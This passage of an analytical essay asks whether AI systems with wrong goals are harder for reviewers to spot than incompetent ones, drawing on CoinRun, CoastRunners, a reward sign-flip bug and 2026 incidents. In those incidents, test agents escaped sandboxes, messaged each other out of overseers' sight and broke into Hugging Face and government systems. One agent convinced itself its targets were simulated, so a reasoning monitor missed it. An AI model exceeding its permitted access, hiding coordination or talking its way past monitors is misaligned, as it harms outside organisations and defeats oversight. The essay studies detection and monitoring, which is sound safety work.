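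Studies of people using a database (Rizzo and colleagues, 1987) and controlling a steel mill (Bagnara and Rizzo, 1989) fit this explanation. People who had made a slip typically suspected a particular error straight away, and this kind of suspicion led to detection most often. Mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge more often left people with a vague sense that something was odd.

But these people were looking for their own errors. The closest parallel in AI is a system that checks its own work, and a system with a wrong goal would find that its actions matched its goal. A human reviewer compares those actions with what the designers wanted, so the reviewer can see the mismatch. When Wioland and Doireau (1995) asked pilots to watch a film of a routine commuter flight and find the crew's errors, the pilots found few of them, mainly mistakes and only a small proportion of slips. This is possibly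 because observers follow events at a fairly general level and do not know exactly what the crew meant to do at each moment. The result also depends on how many errors of each kind the film contained, so it does not establish that observers detect mistakes at a higher rate than slips.

Evidence from nuclear power plants supports the same conclusion. *Behind Human Error* describes a synthesis of several studies of real and simulated emergencies, in which operators sometimes misjudged the state of the plant. The people who detected and corrected these misjudgements were mainly other crew members who came to the situation fresh. So outsiders can be good at catching a wrong plan that looks right to the person carrying it out, if they share the intended goal and know the system well.

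Simple errors are harder to notice than premise 1 suggests. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* tested readers on errors of spelling, grammar and meaning. On average, they missed 39% of the errors when none were marked, but left only 7% uncorrected when the errors were marked for them, so most of the difficulty was in noticing the errors. Skill can make this worse. *Reducing number entry errors* points out that skilled users pay less attention to routine results, and so are more likely to overlook a slip until it causes trouble.

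The comparison with AI is also limited because Reason's category of mistakes includes plans that fail through ignorance, many of which would be capability failures in an AI system. A nuclear operator who misreads the state of the plant still wants to keep it safe, whereas a system with a wrong goal may understand the situation perfectly. The human studies therefore support a narrow version of the argument, that whoever makes a wrong plan has trouble seeing that it is wrong. They give little reason to think that an outside reviewer who knows the intended goal will have the same trouble.

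Accident records cannot show how often people make errors. The engineer Jens Rasmussen, cited in *Behind Human Error*, observed that the "human error" rates in incident reports count only the errors that nobody caught in time. If people catch nearly every slip before it does harm, slips will look rare in the reports however often they happen. Lists of AI incidents have the same bias, and they also leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet.

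## What game-playing agents show

Researchers can study an agent in a simple video game without the gaps found in accident records, because they decide what the agent should achieve, create the conditions in which it fails and can record everything it does.

How easily an observer notices these failures depends on what information they have. Suppose three people check the same agent. The first has only a log of whether it survived and how much progress it made, the second has only its score on the intended goal, and the third watches a video of the run and knows what the agent was supposed to do. If competent pursuit of a wrong goal looks like success, it should fool the first person and at least one of the others.

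### Moving the coin in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, and the coin lies at the far right, beyond obstacles that kill the character on contact. Only the coin earns a reward, and a level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps.

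Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) published the first version of the experiment with the moved coin in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues is a later version of the same work. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. They counted a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and a goal failure if it missed the coin and carried on to the end. The agent generally ignored the coin, though it sometimes ran into it by accident.

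Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. To find out whether it was aiming for the coin, they compared it with a crude program that always moved right and jumped at random, which got the coin in 55.50% of levels. They think the trained agent probably did slightly better because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues checked the same thing by making the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward over 1,000 levels hardly changed, which suggests that it had only collected moved coins by accident.

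The person with the log would probably be satisfied with this agent, because it dodges obstacles and gets as far to the right as it can, as it did in training. The only clue is that it often fails to finish the level. Reaching the wall does not end a level, and in the videos Shah and colleagues selected, the agent is still at the wall when time runs out.

The person with the score would notice a problem, but perhaps not immediately. An agent that gets the coin in 59% of levels has a 7% chance of getting it five times in a row, so even a test built to expose the wrong goal may need several levels to do so. The person would also learn little about the cause from the score, because the trained agent and the crude program score within four percentage points of each other, even though the agent is far more skilful.

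The video makes the failure plain to a viewer who knows that the goal is the coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the study on a discussion forum, where the researcher Neel Nanda, who knew about the coin, praised the videos for clearly demonstrating that "this agent is doing dumb stuff because its objective is non-robust". A viewer who didn't know about the coin might think the agent had succeeded, since players win many games of this type by reaching the far end, and might start to doubt it only when the agent kept jumping at the wall.

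Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. The commenter adamShimi pointed out that 2% was enough to cut goal failures to about a third. If Armstrong and colleagues' figure carries over, an agent that ignores the coin would miss it in about 41% of the altered levels. With 2% of levels altered, that is fewer than one training level in 100. Someone would need to watch about 365 randomly chosen training levels for a 95% chance of seeing a miss. The training algorithm can use such rare evidence because it goes through a vast number of levels and has the correct score for each.

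A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that training may not remove a wrong goal if the levels that expose it are rare. Suppose that the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and that training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses reward only in levels that separate that goal from the intended one. Its average loss is therefore at most α, the share of such levels in training. If α ≤ ε, training can stop at that policy. The theorem doesn't show that this is likely.

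In CoinRun, the correction made goal failures rarer but deaths and stalls more common, so a larger share of the remaining failures were obvious. adamShimi guessed that a few moved coins taught the agent that running right was not enough, without making it competent at anything more complicated. Wentworth's argument about repairs predicts that the share of obvious failures would fall, but it concerns corrections that depend on people noticing a problem. Here the reward reflected every missed coin, whether or not anyone noticed.

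For the 2022 version of the paper, the researchers also let the agent pass through the end wall, to test whether its goal was to move right or to touch the wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the part of its network that estimates future reward gave the highest values just before the wall. It is also unclear whether the agent could have gone for a moved coin at all. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

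### Mazes, keys and chests

The same researchers trained another agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The three observers would react much as they did to CoinRun, because the log would show steady progress to the usual place, the score would be low, and the video would show the agent ignoring the cheese.

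A second maze experiment is harder to judge. The agent learned to fetch a yellow gem that appeared in random places. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it went for the star in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a failure depends on whether the designers wanted gems or yellow things, and the training didn't distinguish between the two. The log and video can't settle the question, and the agent's choices can't be scored until someone decides what the goal was.

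Occasionally the agent got stuck in a corner of the maze and fetched neither object. Anyone can recognize that as a failure, because getting stuck is bad on almost any plausible goal, whereas fetching the star is bad only if the goal was to fetch gems. Incompetence is therefore easier to notice than a wrong goal, but only for someone who does not know the intended goal.

In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

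This wrong goal is less conspicuous than the one in CoinRun. The log would show an agent collecting things. The reward was much lower than in training, but the test levels also had a smaller proportion of chests. Someone looking at the score would need to know how well a good agent does in those levels before blaming the drop on this agent. On video, the detours might look like thoroughness. adamShimi wondered whether the agent's goal was really to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which would mostly waste time.

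At other times the agent spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, instead of opening chests. It was still pursuing keys, but it could not tell a key in the maze from a picture of one it already had. The wrong goal is most visible here, where the agent's skill also fails, so a viewer would notice the behavior at once but would probably attribute it to confusion.

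### Following the wrong partner

The agent that visits coloured spheres with a partner is a clearer counterexample to the common claim. Shah and colleagues took it from earlier research on learning by copying others. During training, the expert partner led the way for a while and then disappeared at a random moment. The agent therefore learned both to follow the partner and to remember the order of the spheres after it left, although following earned no reward in itself.

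In the test, the partner stayed for the whole run. The researchers tried several kinds of partner, each in 100 randomly generated worlds with five spheres. With the anti-expert, the agent scored far below a policy that acted at random.

The log would again look excellent, because the agent gets past every obstacle and reaches one sphere after another. But the score would alarm the second person more than an incompetent agent's would, since an agent that did nothing would finish near zero. A score far below chance also suggests that something is steering the agent, because an agent that was merely lost could not choose the wrong sphere so consistently. The failure is just as plain in the videos, which the researchers picked at random.

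The score distinguishes the agent that followed the anti-expert from the agent that got stuck because this game penalizes wrong spheres. If wrong spheres had earned nothing, both agents might have finished near zero, and someone who saw only the score would have had trouble telling them apart, as in CoinRun.

### Shields, trees and needless questions

Some wrong goals lower the score so little that even someone checking it may not suspect a problem. Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14-by-14 grid. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both vanish. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

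One agent trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In a 200-step test, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favoring shields over apples. Agents trained on 100-step or 200-step games switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

The person with the log would see that the agent was alive and had plenty of protection. The person with the score would see it keep rising, because the agent still ate some apples. Shah and colleagues could see the shortfall because they compared this agent with one trained on longer games. A viewer might find it odd to gather shields where there are no monsters, or might take it for caution. This case comes closest to what the common claim predicts. But an agent that was simply slow at reaching apples could have the same shortfall, and no one would notice it any sooner from the score.

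In another of their games, the score was at its best shortly before the failure. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops on a grid that holds up to ten. While n trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears is

r = 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

The chance that a new tree grows is about 0.29 with nine trees left, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously, and nobody resets the game. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement helped, whether the goal was to chop sustainably or as fast as possible. As it improved, its reward rose to a peak, but then the trees disappeared in most copies of the game. The reward stayed near zero for a long time before the agent learned to leave some trees standing.

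Until the peak, the log and the score would both have looked better than ever, though a viewer who tracked the number of trees could have foreseen the problem. However, it is disputable whether the agent had a wrong goal. *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a discussion of these experiments, includes an objection that the agent merely lacked foresight. On this view, the deforestation was a capability failure, because a simple learner has to make the mistake once before it can learn from it.

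Shah and colleagues also found an example in a language model, Gopher. They gave it ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, after asking the user for their values. The instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still produced a question before the answer. Given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" and, after the user replied with 6, gave the correct answer, 8. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a goal of asking at least one question.

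A log would show that the conversation reached an answer, and a score that counted only correct answers would be perfect. The score would be lower if it also covered the rest of the intended goal, which was to ask the user as little as possible. Anyone who read the conversation would notice the problem.

The published transcripts also contain an ordinary mistake. Gopher had to evaluate 6 + u. It requested the value of u, which was −4, and then answered −4 instead of 2. The conversation looks normal unless the reader does the sum. In this pair of examples, the wrong goal is easier to notice than the lack of skill.

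### Checking whether behaviour has a purpose

Premise 3 of the argument was that reviewers take order and purpose as signs of success. Nobody in these experiments had to judge that way, but Langosco and colleagues' formal definition includes a similar automatic measure, which rates how purposeful a path is by comparing "agent" and "device" explanations of it.

The calculation uses paths through a 20-by-20 grid. In the agent explanation, a walker heads for a goal square but takes a random step with probability ε. The researchers gave every candidate goal square the same prior weight. For each square, they calculated the probability of the path, averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. In the device explanation, a fixed rule chooses a direction based on what is directly ahead, such as an empty cell or a wall. The researchers gave every such rule the same weight and also allowed for random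 steps.

Long paths have tiny probabilities, so the results appear as negative logarithms. A lower number means that the explanation fits better.

| Path | Agent explanation, −log p | Device explanation, −log p | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
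| Wanders when it starts away from a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the second path, the agent explanation makes the observed steps millions of times more probable than the device explanation. For the third, the device explanation fits about 14 times better. The misdirected path scores as well as the correct ones because the agent explanation allows any square to be the goal, including the one where the goal used to be. A monitor that checked only for coherent behaviour would therefore catch only the incompetent walker.

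This strongly supports the common claim, but only for that kind of monitor. The same calculation could also identify the square that best explains the path, and anyone who knew where the goal was would then see the mismatch.

The researchers also made the incompetent walker easy to detect. They generated all the paths themselves instead of taking them from a trained agent. Their incompetent walker moved at random for 50 time steps unless it happened to cross the memorized route, which it then followed. A coherence check is well suited to detecting randomness, but an unskilled system that made the same error every time might look much more purposeful.

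Conversely, an agent that learns the wrong lesson in training can behave incoherently. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that easily beat its computer opponent at Pong, a simple version of table tennis. Maps of what influenced the agent's decisions suggested that it was aiming the ball past the opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could not return the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost perfectly correlated in the normal game (0.996), so the agent had probably been using the paddle to locate the ball.

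Like a proxy goal, this reliance on the paddle went unnoticed until someone created a situation in which it mattered. It then looked like plain incompetence, and all three observers would have caught it. Under the definitions used so far, it counts as a capability failure because the agent stopped playing competently. Goal failures as a group look so purposeful partly because researchers classify cases in which the agent stops acting purposefully as capability failures.

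### What the researchers knew in advance

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the intended goal and could score it automatically. They also built the situations in which the intended and proxy goals led to different behavior. Both advantages make a wrong goal easier to find. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have kept passing ordinary levels if nobody had thought to move the coin. These experiments therefore cannot show how often people would run into such a situation without looking for it.

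Neither team measured how often reviewers recognize each kind of failure. The verdicts of the three imaginary observers are inferences from the published scores and videos. CoinRun would suit a test, because Langosco and colleagues also produced a capability failure in that game by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives. Reviewers could watch unlabelled recordings of both failures, along with successful runs, and flag the ones that looked wrong. Only some reviewers would know about the coin, and the maze experiment with the star and the gem suggests that this knowledge would make a large difference.

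The games also cannot show how often training produces wrong goals. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, and they acknowledge that such examples give little information about how likely it is. The agent with the misleading partner is an exception, which *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes as "behaviour that we didn't design". In the discussion of how hard the examples were to find, one reader concluded that agents keep their skill while pursuing a wrong goal only in weird circumstances. The person who replied accepted this for the systems of the time, but not for future systems with more general abilities.

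Shah and colleagues suggested a more systematic test that varies the features that stay fixed in training and counts how many of the changes expose a wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training history. It too uses a deliberately simple setting, in which agents learn to pursue either one goal object or two in succession.

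Researchers do not always have to guess the proxy goal in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a form of training in which a second program searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, those will be levels where the cheese is somewhere else. The paper proves that if training brings the agent's worst average shortfall to within ε of the lowest achievable, the agent will also be within ε of the best score on any mix of the available levels. In experiments, current versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but did not always prevent the agent from learning the proxy goal.

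This removes the need to know the proxy goal, but testers must still know the intended one. The method works only if the two goals lead to different behavior in some of the available levels and the score is reliable in those levels. A game designer can usually provide such levels and a reliable score. A company that reviews a coding assistant's work may have no reliable score for good code, and may be unable to create the situations in which the assistant would behave differently.

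## When strange behaviour gives a wrong goal away

Some wrong goals lead to behaviour so absurd that a reviewer can notice something is wrong without a reliable score or a specially built test.

### A boat that went round in circles

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains that the researchers assumed the points would reflect the goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems play racing games.

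The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It turned in a large circle there, timing its movements to hit the targets as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points in CoastRunners as a *shaping reward*, which rewards intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that every position has a value and the agent receives the change in value when it moves. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a boat that circles back to its starting point then gains nothing overall. In CoastRunners, however, the targets gave points again on every lap.

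Clark and Amodei do not say who first noticed the circling or how long it took. Someone presumably watched the boat, since its score was better than a human's and could hardly have shown what was wrong. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's runs might have prevented the problem, which suggests they expected people to recognize it easily.

A viewer who saw only the video could conclude that the boat cannot steer, because it burns, crashes and goes backwards. Only the high score shows how skilfully it was collecting points. Still, the video made the general problem of badly chosen rewards easy to grasp, and jbkjr and Langosco hoped their CoinRun videos would do the same for goal misgeneralization.

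### A language model trained towards the worst ratings

Competent pursuit of a wrong goal can be just as obvious in text. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), researchers trained a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People chose the best of four continuations, and a second model learned to predict their choices by giving each continuation y of a passage x a score r(x, y). Training then pushed the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model, ρ, so that it would keep writing natural English. The ideal result gives each continuation the probability

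π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where a larger β means a stronger pull towards the original model's way of writing.

During one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for straying from natural language. The two reversals left the penalty working as intended, so the model still wrote natural language while it pursued bad ratings. The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when it had to continue an innocent passage.

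In this case the writing was fluent, yet nobody could have mistaken it for success. That conflicts with the common claim, which implies that gibberish reveals a failure and fluent writing hides it. The researchers noticed the problem only after training had finished because they were asleep while it ran, so the delay doesn't indicate how hard the failure was to recognize.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that letting any rater stop the training could have prevented the failure, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets factory workers stop the production line. This assumes that raters would have seen the explicit text during the run. Without a way to stop the training, they could only give the text low ratings, and because the sign was reversed, the training rewarded text with low ratings.

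### What a reviewer needs

Strange behaviour exposes a wrong goal when five conditions hold. The reviewer has to be checking the system's work, know what success looks like, and see the behaviour or its outcome, not only a summary. The system has to pursue the wrong goal to an extreme, and situations where the wrong goal and the intended goal lead to different behaviour have to be common enough for the reviewer to meet one. Changing one condition at a time in the boat race shows what each contributes.

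A viewer who has never heard of CoastRunners and thinks it is a contest to hit targets would watch the same video and see the circling boat as an excellent player that drives roughly. The viewer's recognition rate, r, would fall close to 0 even if they watched carefully, because the boat is winning by the game's own scoring.

Someone who knows about the race but sees only the benchmark score will be just as satisfied. The score will even suggest that the agent races better than people do. A list of finishing times is also a summary, but it would expose the problem as well as the video does. A summary is misleading here when it reports the quantity the system is pursuing.

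If the boat pursued points less single-mindedly, it might complete the course but sometimes swing wide to hit extra targets, and finish a few seconds late. This failure would be harder to notice, and a viewer who did notice it would be more likely to mistake the detours for poor steering, which would also make a boat swing wide.

Situations that reveal the wrong goal could also be rare. Suppose the boat circles just as absurdly, but only one course in 200 has a suitable lagoon, and racing is the best way to collect points on all the others. Anyone who saw the circling would recognize it at once, but a reviewer who watched 50 randomly chosen courses would have a 78% chance of never seeing it, and would need to watch about 600 to reduce that chance to 5%.

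If nobody watches, the boat can circle until training ends. No cases are reviewed, so the chance of missing the failure is 100%, however obvious it would have been. The developers of the language model with the reversed sign left it training unwatched while they slept, and saw the failure only when they woke up.

Most of these changes would also hide incompetence. A clumsy boat will go unnoticed if nobody is watching, if it is only slightly clumsy, or if it is clumsy on one course in 200. The exceptions are when the viewer doesn't know the goal or sees only the score. A boat that keeps hitting the bank and collects few points would still look bad to either viewer, whereas the circling boat would look excellent. In this example, the common claim that wrong goals are harder to detect than incompetence is true for reviewers who have the wrong idea of success or rely on a measurement that the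 system is pursuing, but not for a reviewer who knows the goal and watches the race.

### Escapes that nobody noticed for months

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had escaped from cybersecurity tests and gained access to other organizations' systems. An agent breaking into a real company's computers would alarm anyone who saw it happening, but both companies took a long time to find out.

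According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on an internal software service on 12 May. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it became unavailable. The security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

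Over the following days, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity involving login credentials, and the next day investigators connected that activity to the intrusion. This was 69 days after the first message and about eight weeks after employees first saw something odd.

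Many of these agents behaved this way. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident independently. It found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The behaviour was extreme and common, and some people had seen early signs of it, but they and the people who had to respond to the outage had different information. The outage also shows that a competent system can cause an ordinary breakdown. Staff noticed it immediately and repaired it before they understood the behaviour behind it.

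OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July, found suspicious records that day and had identified three incidents by the next. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either.

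Finding the incidents took about a day once someone was looking for them, but a casual check would probably have missed them. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs searched. Someone going through all the runs in random order would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. Anthropic acknowledged that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

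In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that its automated search had missed. They included a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. In October, the company disclosed that its agents had also meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

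A system's own explanation can make alarming behaviour look acceptable. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type of monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed one of them. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

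It is debatable whether the Anthropic incidents were goal failures. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. After further analysis, it decided that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and reckless in pursuing their task, but it found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercises. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how long competent and plainly unacceptable behaviour can go unnoticed than of how often models have wrong goals.

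Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence. METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and by what it did to avoid detection. In 25 cases the agent did some of both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. But no agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of its actions, so routine monitoring could have caught them all if developers had applied it. However, the list would not include agents that successfully hid what they did.

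### Would anyone miss a grossly wrong goal?

The boat and the reversed sign suggest an objection to the common claim that wrong goals are harder to detect than incompetence. Perhaps people will notice any goal that is badly wrong and miss only those that are slightly wrong. If so, the failures that people miss should mostly matter little.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) provides some support for this view while criticizing the argument that AI agents are likely to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad accepts that some wrong goals may arise and escape detection, but points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly anyone would worry about it. The power-seeking argument requires systems with goals so wrong that they would accept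 human disempowerment to achieve them.

According to Thorstad, no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to that degree, and many involve very simple systems, such as the game-playing agent that collected too many keys. Thorstad expects the range of such errors to narrow as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. Language models also understand a good deal about morality. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

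Some evidence also suggests that monitors are better at catching serious misbehaviour than minor misbehaviour. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of situations from internal use in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions. The system caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the company's network without a good reason. But OpenAI already knew about the misbehaviour in these situations, so the test cannot show how the system would handle an unfamiliar kind.

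A second result from Ziegler and colleagues fits the objection. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human judgements for each task. The models learned mostly to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers had wanted something better than copying, and admit they failed to detect and penalize the raters' preference for it. Tens of thousands of human judgements didn't correct the copying, whereas one look at the explicit text was enough to reveal the sign error. Copying was also a much smaller failure, because copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate.

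The objection holds for the recognition rate, since reviewers are more likely to flag a gross divergence than a slight one when they see it. But it leaves out the exposure rate, p. A system can depart enormously from the intended behaviour and still do so rarely.

In an invented example, one system diverges slightly from the intended goal in half of all cases, and reviewers recognize 2% of those divergences. Another does something outrageous in one case in 100, and reviewers recognize it every time. Both systems have a 1% chance of being flagged in each case, so after 100 independent cases there is a 37% chance that nobody has flagged anything. Catching the slight divergence more often requires reviewers who know what to look for. Any competent reviewer can recognize the outrageous behaviour, but someone has to examine more cases or choose them better.

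Anthropic's six runs are a real example of behaviour that was gross and rare. An agent clearly shouldn't break into a stranger's systems, but only one run in about 23,500 showed this behaviour. Since developers correct many of the failures they find, the gross failures that remain after release will tend to be rare. The OpenAI incident is another problem for the objection, because it shows that even gross and common behaviour can continue for weeks if nobody connects the signs.

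The incidents, which involved sophisticated agents, also weaken Thorstad's appeal to what language models understand. One of Anthropic's models wrote that its planned step would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated and went ahead. Anthropic later replayed parts of that run with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not change significantly. It abandoned its original plan only when told unambiguously that it was on the live internet. A model's answer to a question about an obviously bad plan may therefore reveal little about what it will do many hours into a difficult task.

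Thorstad's narrower point still holds, since Anthropic's models stayed within their assigned exercises and did nothing close to disempowering humanity. Although the incidents cannot show that extreme goals exist, they do show that finding no strange behaviour in a sample of tests is weak evidence against such goals unless the tests include situations where those goals would affect behaviour. If such situations are rare in testing but common after release, the strange behaviour will be easy to notice only once the system is in use.

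## When incompetence looks like success

Wrong goals are not always hard to detect, because strange behaviour can expose them. The common claim that they are harder to detect than incompetence also depends on premise 1, that incompetence shows up as breakdown, nonsense or missed targets.

This fits the agent that got stuck near the top of its map when researchers flipped its view, and a program that crashes as soon as someone runs it. Neither produces anything that resembles finished work, but current language models nearly always do. They have learned what a medical answer, a list of references or a database query looks like, and they can write one whether or not they have the facts right. A gap in their knowledge doesn't necessarily change how the answer looks, and readers without expertise have to judge it largely by its appearance.

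In February 2025, researchers asked five popular chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Half of the answers were inaccurate and incomplete, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. That figure does not show how many of the poor answers a patient would have believed.

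An answer can also fail without containing a false statement. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly concluded that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But the rule requires two years of residence in the five years before the sale, so she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. The agent did not mention this deadline, which would matter if the sale fell through or dragged on. Anna could have noticed the omission only if she already knew the rule.

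### From no answer to a wrong answer

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, traced how this kind of error spread as language models improved. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023, so the results describe older models. The tests covered five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling words, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, for example by extracting the domain from an email address. The researchers phrased each task in 15 ways and used simple rules to sort about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, hedges and text that did not answer the question at all.

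The earliest models often wrote text that nobody could interpret as an answer. Models with further training, such as training to follow instructions, gave more correct answers but also markedly more incorrect ones, because avoidance fell by more than accuracy rose. Avoidance had almost disappeared in GPT-4. The models also did not reliably avoid questions that were too hard for them, since errors became more frequent with difficulty but avoidance mostly did not.

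Failures are harder to detect when a model gives a wrong answer instead of no answer. Suppose an older model, given 100 questions, answers 40 correctly, leaves 50 unanswered and gets 10 wrong. A newer model answers 70 correctly, leaves 5 unanswered and gets 25 wrong. Users notice every missing answer but accept 30% of the wrong ones. The newer model fails half as often, 30 times instead of 60, but its users overlook seven or eight failures instead of three. The share of failures they overlook rises from 5% to 25%.

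Zhou and colleagues tested how well people check such answers by showing the models' outputs to volunteers recruited online, mostly non-experts. The volunteers marked each output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They typically marked 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as correct, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*. The recognition rate, r, was therefore at most about 0.6 to 0.9, and somewhat lower if "unsure" does not count as flagging an error.

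People could tell which questions were hard, but they still weren't suspicious enough of the answers. Zhou and colleagues found only two kinds of question on which volunteers rarely accepted a wrong answer: easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are simple to check, since anyone can redo a short sum or compare the letters of a proposed word with the scrambled ones.

The decline in avoidance was partly a choice. Zhou and colleagues note that developers usually trained models in ways that penalized hedging, and one group had explicitly aimed for a model that was never evasive. A model that says "I don't know" makes its own incompetence visible, and training can remove that signal without supplying the missing knowledge. (Training on people's approval may also make the wrong answers themselves more convincing.)

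The study left out models that use outside tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer systems, including o1-preview, which reasons at length. The examples are anecdotal, so they cannot show how common the problems were.

### Agents that hand in wrong work

A chatbot's user can read the whole answer, but an agent may take dozens of steps and then return code or a single number, which may depend on an assumption the user never sees.

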